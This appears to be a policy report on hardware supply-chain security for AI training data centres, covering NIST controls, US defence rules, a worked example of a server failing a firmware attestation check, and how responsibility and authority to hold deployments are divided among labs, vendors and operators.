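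SP 800-53 also has a control, SR-2(1), for setting up a supply-chain risk team. The control's discussion section, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, suggests members from security, IT, contracting, legal, logistics and purchasing, among others. The Art of Service's *FedRAMP High SR-2(1)* places the control in the FedRAMP High baseline, the strictest set of rules for cloud services sold to US agencies.

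Hardware engineers appear on the list only under "other relevant functions". An AI lab should include one anyway, because a lawyer or a buyer probably can't judge whether a supplier's explanation of strange firmware is true.

The control leaves each organisation to choose the members and their tasks, and it covers only one organisation at a time. Responsibility is harder to divide between organisations. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres, where users want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights from sabotage, and operators want protection from malicious customers. The draft does not assign particular hardware checks, such as comparing firmware with reference values, to any of the three.

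In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein interprets NIST's draft guidance as a "shared responsibility", the firm's phrase rather than NIST's, that falls more heavily on operators. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the firm expects that parts of the final version may enter federal contracts, as SP 800-53 did. The firm encourages companies to ask NIST for flexibility on their duties, so its clients have an interest in a less demanding interpretation.

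The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of AI training. Its main finding is that none were designed for training clusters, so labs and operators either treat their buildings as ordinary data centres or improvise. It recommends treating the network that connects the BMCs as one of the most sensitive in the building, vetting firmware suppliers, and writing incident response plans in advance.

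The analysis assumes a data centre with one owner and one tenant, the easiest case for deciding who is responsible. Even in that case, it finds that buyers have little leverage over the few companies that make AI hardware.

### Duties under US law

Two recent US documents create duties that cover hardware, and both work mainly through government contracts. The first, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), is part of the annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), enacted on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires, covering counterfeit parts, tampering, insider threats and continuous monitoring. The Secretary must then amend the defence purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework.

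Until that happens, contractors have no new checks to perform. The law required a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework itself. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* predicts that the requirements will also reach contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's system for assessing its suppliers.

The law is also unclear about how much hardware it covers. Its definition of covered technology includes "all associated components" of an AI system, but the examples are source code, model weights, algorithms, data and evaluation software, with no mention of chips or servers. The reference to counterfeit parts suggests that Congress had hardware in mind, and the department could clarify this when it writes the framework.

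The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, counts chips, servers and accelerators as part of the AI technology stack. It requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

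That is a demanding rule for hardware. The memorandum allows agencies to meet it "through contractual clauses or other means", but a clause that forbids a company from changing a machine does not remove the company's ability to do so. An agency would have to control the installation of every firmware update itself, and would have trouble accepting a GPU that stops working when a location check fails.

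A White House memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to write basic AI security practices and submit standard test methods for review. It sets no date for publication, which comes after the review. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements. Neither document gives any hardware duties to labs that do no business with the government's defence and intelligence agencies.

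### What each party can check

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because no party can inspect the whole machine. The company that runs the data centre can't examine the circuits, and the company that knows them best usually has no access to the site.

| Party | What it can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Design files, factory test results, the identity of each chip | Its factories and design-software suppliers, and how others treat the chip after sale |
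| Server maker | The parts it fits, images of its boards, the firmware it loads | The circuits in the chips, and firmware code from its suppliers |
| Data-centre operator | Doors, cameras, visitors, the condition of arriving crates | What its tenants' machines contain |
| Cloud provider | Signed measurements, BMCs, repairs, faults across its fleet | The makers' circuits, signing keys and reference values |
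| AI lab | Reports from each machine, repeated calculations, contract terms | On rented machines, also the provider's staff, BMCs and repairs |
| Auditor | Records, procedures and the machines it samples | That the client shows it everything relevant |
| Government | Export filings, sites it inspects, secret intelligence | Makers' design files and owners' declarations, unless it can compel proof |

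Some companies fill several rows. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators and runs its own cloud.

### A server that fails its check

These parties have to work together when, for example, an AI lab buys 400 servers with eight GPUs each and installs them in a rented hall.

When the servers arrive, the lab's admission service sends each one a nonce and requests signed measurements. The reports from 399 servers match their reference values. Server 212 returns a valid signature and the right nonce, but the hash of its BMC firmware is wrong. The service automatically refuses to issue a certificate, so the server cannot receive any work, and no engineer has to decide whether the problem is serious enough to block it.

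The engineer on call quarantines the server by cutting it off from every other machine, including on the management network. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) recommends automating this step as well, though Eclypsium sells software for the purpose. The engineer leaves the power on to preserve what is in the BMC's working memory. Reinstalling the firmware would be the quickest repair, but it would destroy the evidence. Fifteen other servers have shared a network with server 212 since delivery, so the service measures them again, and all pass.

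**Investigation.** Two people go to the rack, one from the lab and one from the company that runs the hall. They save the BMC's memory and logs, photograph the server, and compare its seals and parts with the delivery records. The BMC module has a serial number that is not on the parts list. A hardware engineer removes the module and reads the firmware straight from its storage chip, since a compromised BMC could hand over a clean copy. What the lab does next depends on what the engineer finds:

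| Firmware on the chip | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Newer release, valid signature | The factory updated it before the lab had the new reference value | Hold this server and ask the maker for proof |
| Older release, valid signature | Old stock, or someone restored a release with a known flaw | Hold this server, search its logs, look for the same release elsewhere |
| Test version with debugging on | A mistake at the factory | Replace the module and check the debug settings of the whole delivery |
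| Altered code, no valid signature | Damaged storage or tampering | Hold the whole delivery and bring in outside investigators |

**Vendor contact.** Server 212 has a newer release with a valid signature. The lab's supply-chain manager calls the server maker, using the number in the purchase contract, not one from the delivery papers. The manager sends the hash and serial numbers but keeps the module as evidence.

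The maker replies that the original module failed its final test. A technician fitted a spare that already had the new release, and nobody corrected the parts list. The lab asks for the repair record, the spare's serial number and a signed reference value, and all three match what its engineers found.

An honest mistake is now by far the most likely explanation. But an intruder who controlled the maker's records and signing key could have produced the same answers, so the lab also asks the company that wrote the BMC firmware to confirm the hash.

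The lab installs a new module with the approved release and repeats the arrival checks, because people have opened the server since they were last done. An engineer who took no part in the investigation approves the server for use, and server 212 starts work four days late. The lab stores the old module in case another like it turns up.

### Authority to stop a deployment

Holding server 212 for four days loses 768 GPU-hours, worth about $2,300 at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour. Holding the whole delivery would lose 307,200 GPU-hours, worth about $920,000, which is enough that someone would ask who had approved it.

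A lab can compare this cost with the harm it might avoid. Holding the machines is worthwhile when:

`p × L > C`

Here p is the chance that the hold prevents a compromise, L is the loss from a compromise and C is the cost of the hold. If a stolen or sabotaged model would cost the lab $1 billion, holding one server makes sense even if the chance is one in 400,000. Holding all 400 makes sense only if the chance is better than about one in 1,100. The chance is probably lower than that for a newer release with a valid signature, but far higher for altered firmware with no signature.

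These are guesses, and the person making them may have a reason to guess low. Most of these documents treat speed as part of the job. OpenAI asks Host Assurance to preserve "deployment throughput", and Anthropic wants no effect on training performance. Section 1513 instructs the Secretary of Defense to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of security. These demands are reasonable, since a check that idles thousands of healthy GPUs will not last long. But an engineer whose manager counts servers brought online will feel the effects of a delay immediately and may never learn of the compromise it prevented. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

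The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means that nobody can both cause a problem and approve it. The team that needs the servers should not be able to release them from quarantine. In the Supermicro-linked case, defendants allegedly both wanted the sales and got the compliance team's holds lifted. Apple avoids this by requiring three teams to take part in certifying a server.

Reference values need the same protection, because anyone who can add a hash to the approved list can make altered firmware pass on every machine. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive commands, especially those involving model weights and the keys that protect them, and let each organisation decide which other commands count as sensitive. Commands that change reference values should be included.

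None of the four job advertisements specifies who can overrule a failed check. The engineer for OpenAI's own hardware gathers evidence to "support launch decisions", which suggests someone else makes them. That is sensible as long as the decision-maker has to record a reason for going ahead.

Emergencies will sometimes justify an exception, and a lab should decide the terms in advance. For example, an exception might expire after 72 hours and bar the server from accessing the most valuable weights.

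Separation of duties is weakest at the top of the organization. Under the SL5 draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a building meets the standard, whereas the government does this for its own secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An outside auditor, like the one Apple hired, would help.

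### Gaps between the parties

The lab in the example owned its servers. If it had rented them, the cloud provider would have found the mismatch, and the lab might never have heard about it. OpenAI expects Host Assurance to keep "a consistent bar" across providers, but it can do that only if the providers share their evidence. A rental contract could entitle the lab to signed measurements from every machine, prompt notice of failures and a say in what happens to suspect parts. SP 800-53 advises buyers to put acceptance criteria and the division of responsibility into their contracts.

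The lab also has no contract with the company that wrote the BMC firmware, so that company may not answer the lab's questions. The basic wording of SR-13 requires an inventory only of direct suppliers, which would include the server maker but not a firmware company such as American Megatrends. The SL5 draft extends the inventory to all suppliers and calls for direct suppliers to pass security requirements down to their own suppliers. Smaller buyers will struggle to insist on this when they are competing for scarce GPUs.

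Inside the lab, the gap in responsibility is between the security and reliability teams. A reliability engineer will normally return a GPU that gives wrong results. The security team should still receive a list of returned parts, with their serial numbers and errors, so it can notice when several came from the same delivery.

Government help is still being developed. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include help with vetting staff and securing data centres. NIST (2026) reports that specialists at a hardware security workshop recommended verifiable components and purchasing rules that reward them.

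No one in these arrangements is responsible for comparing findings across companies. Suppose ten labs each found an unexpected BMC module in one server, and the manufacturer told each lab that a technician had fitted a spare. Each lab could reasonably close its case, and only the manufacturer would know that it had given the same explanation ten times.
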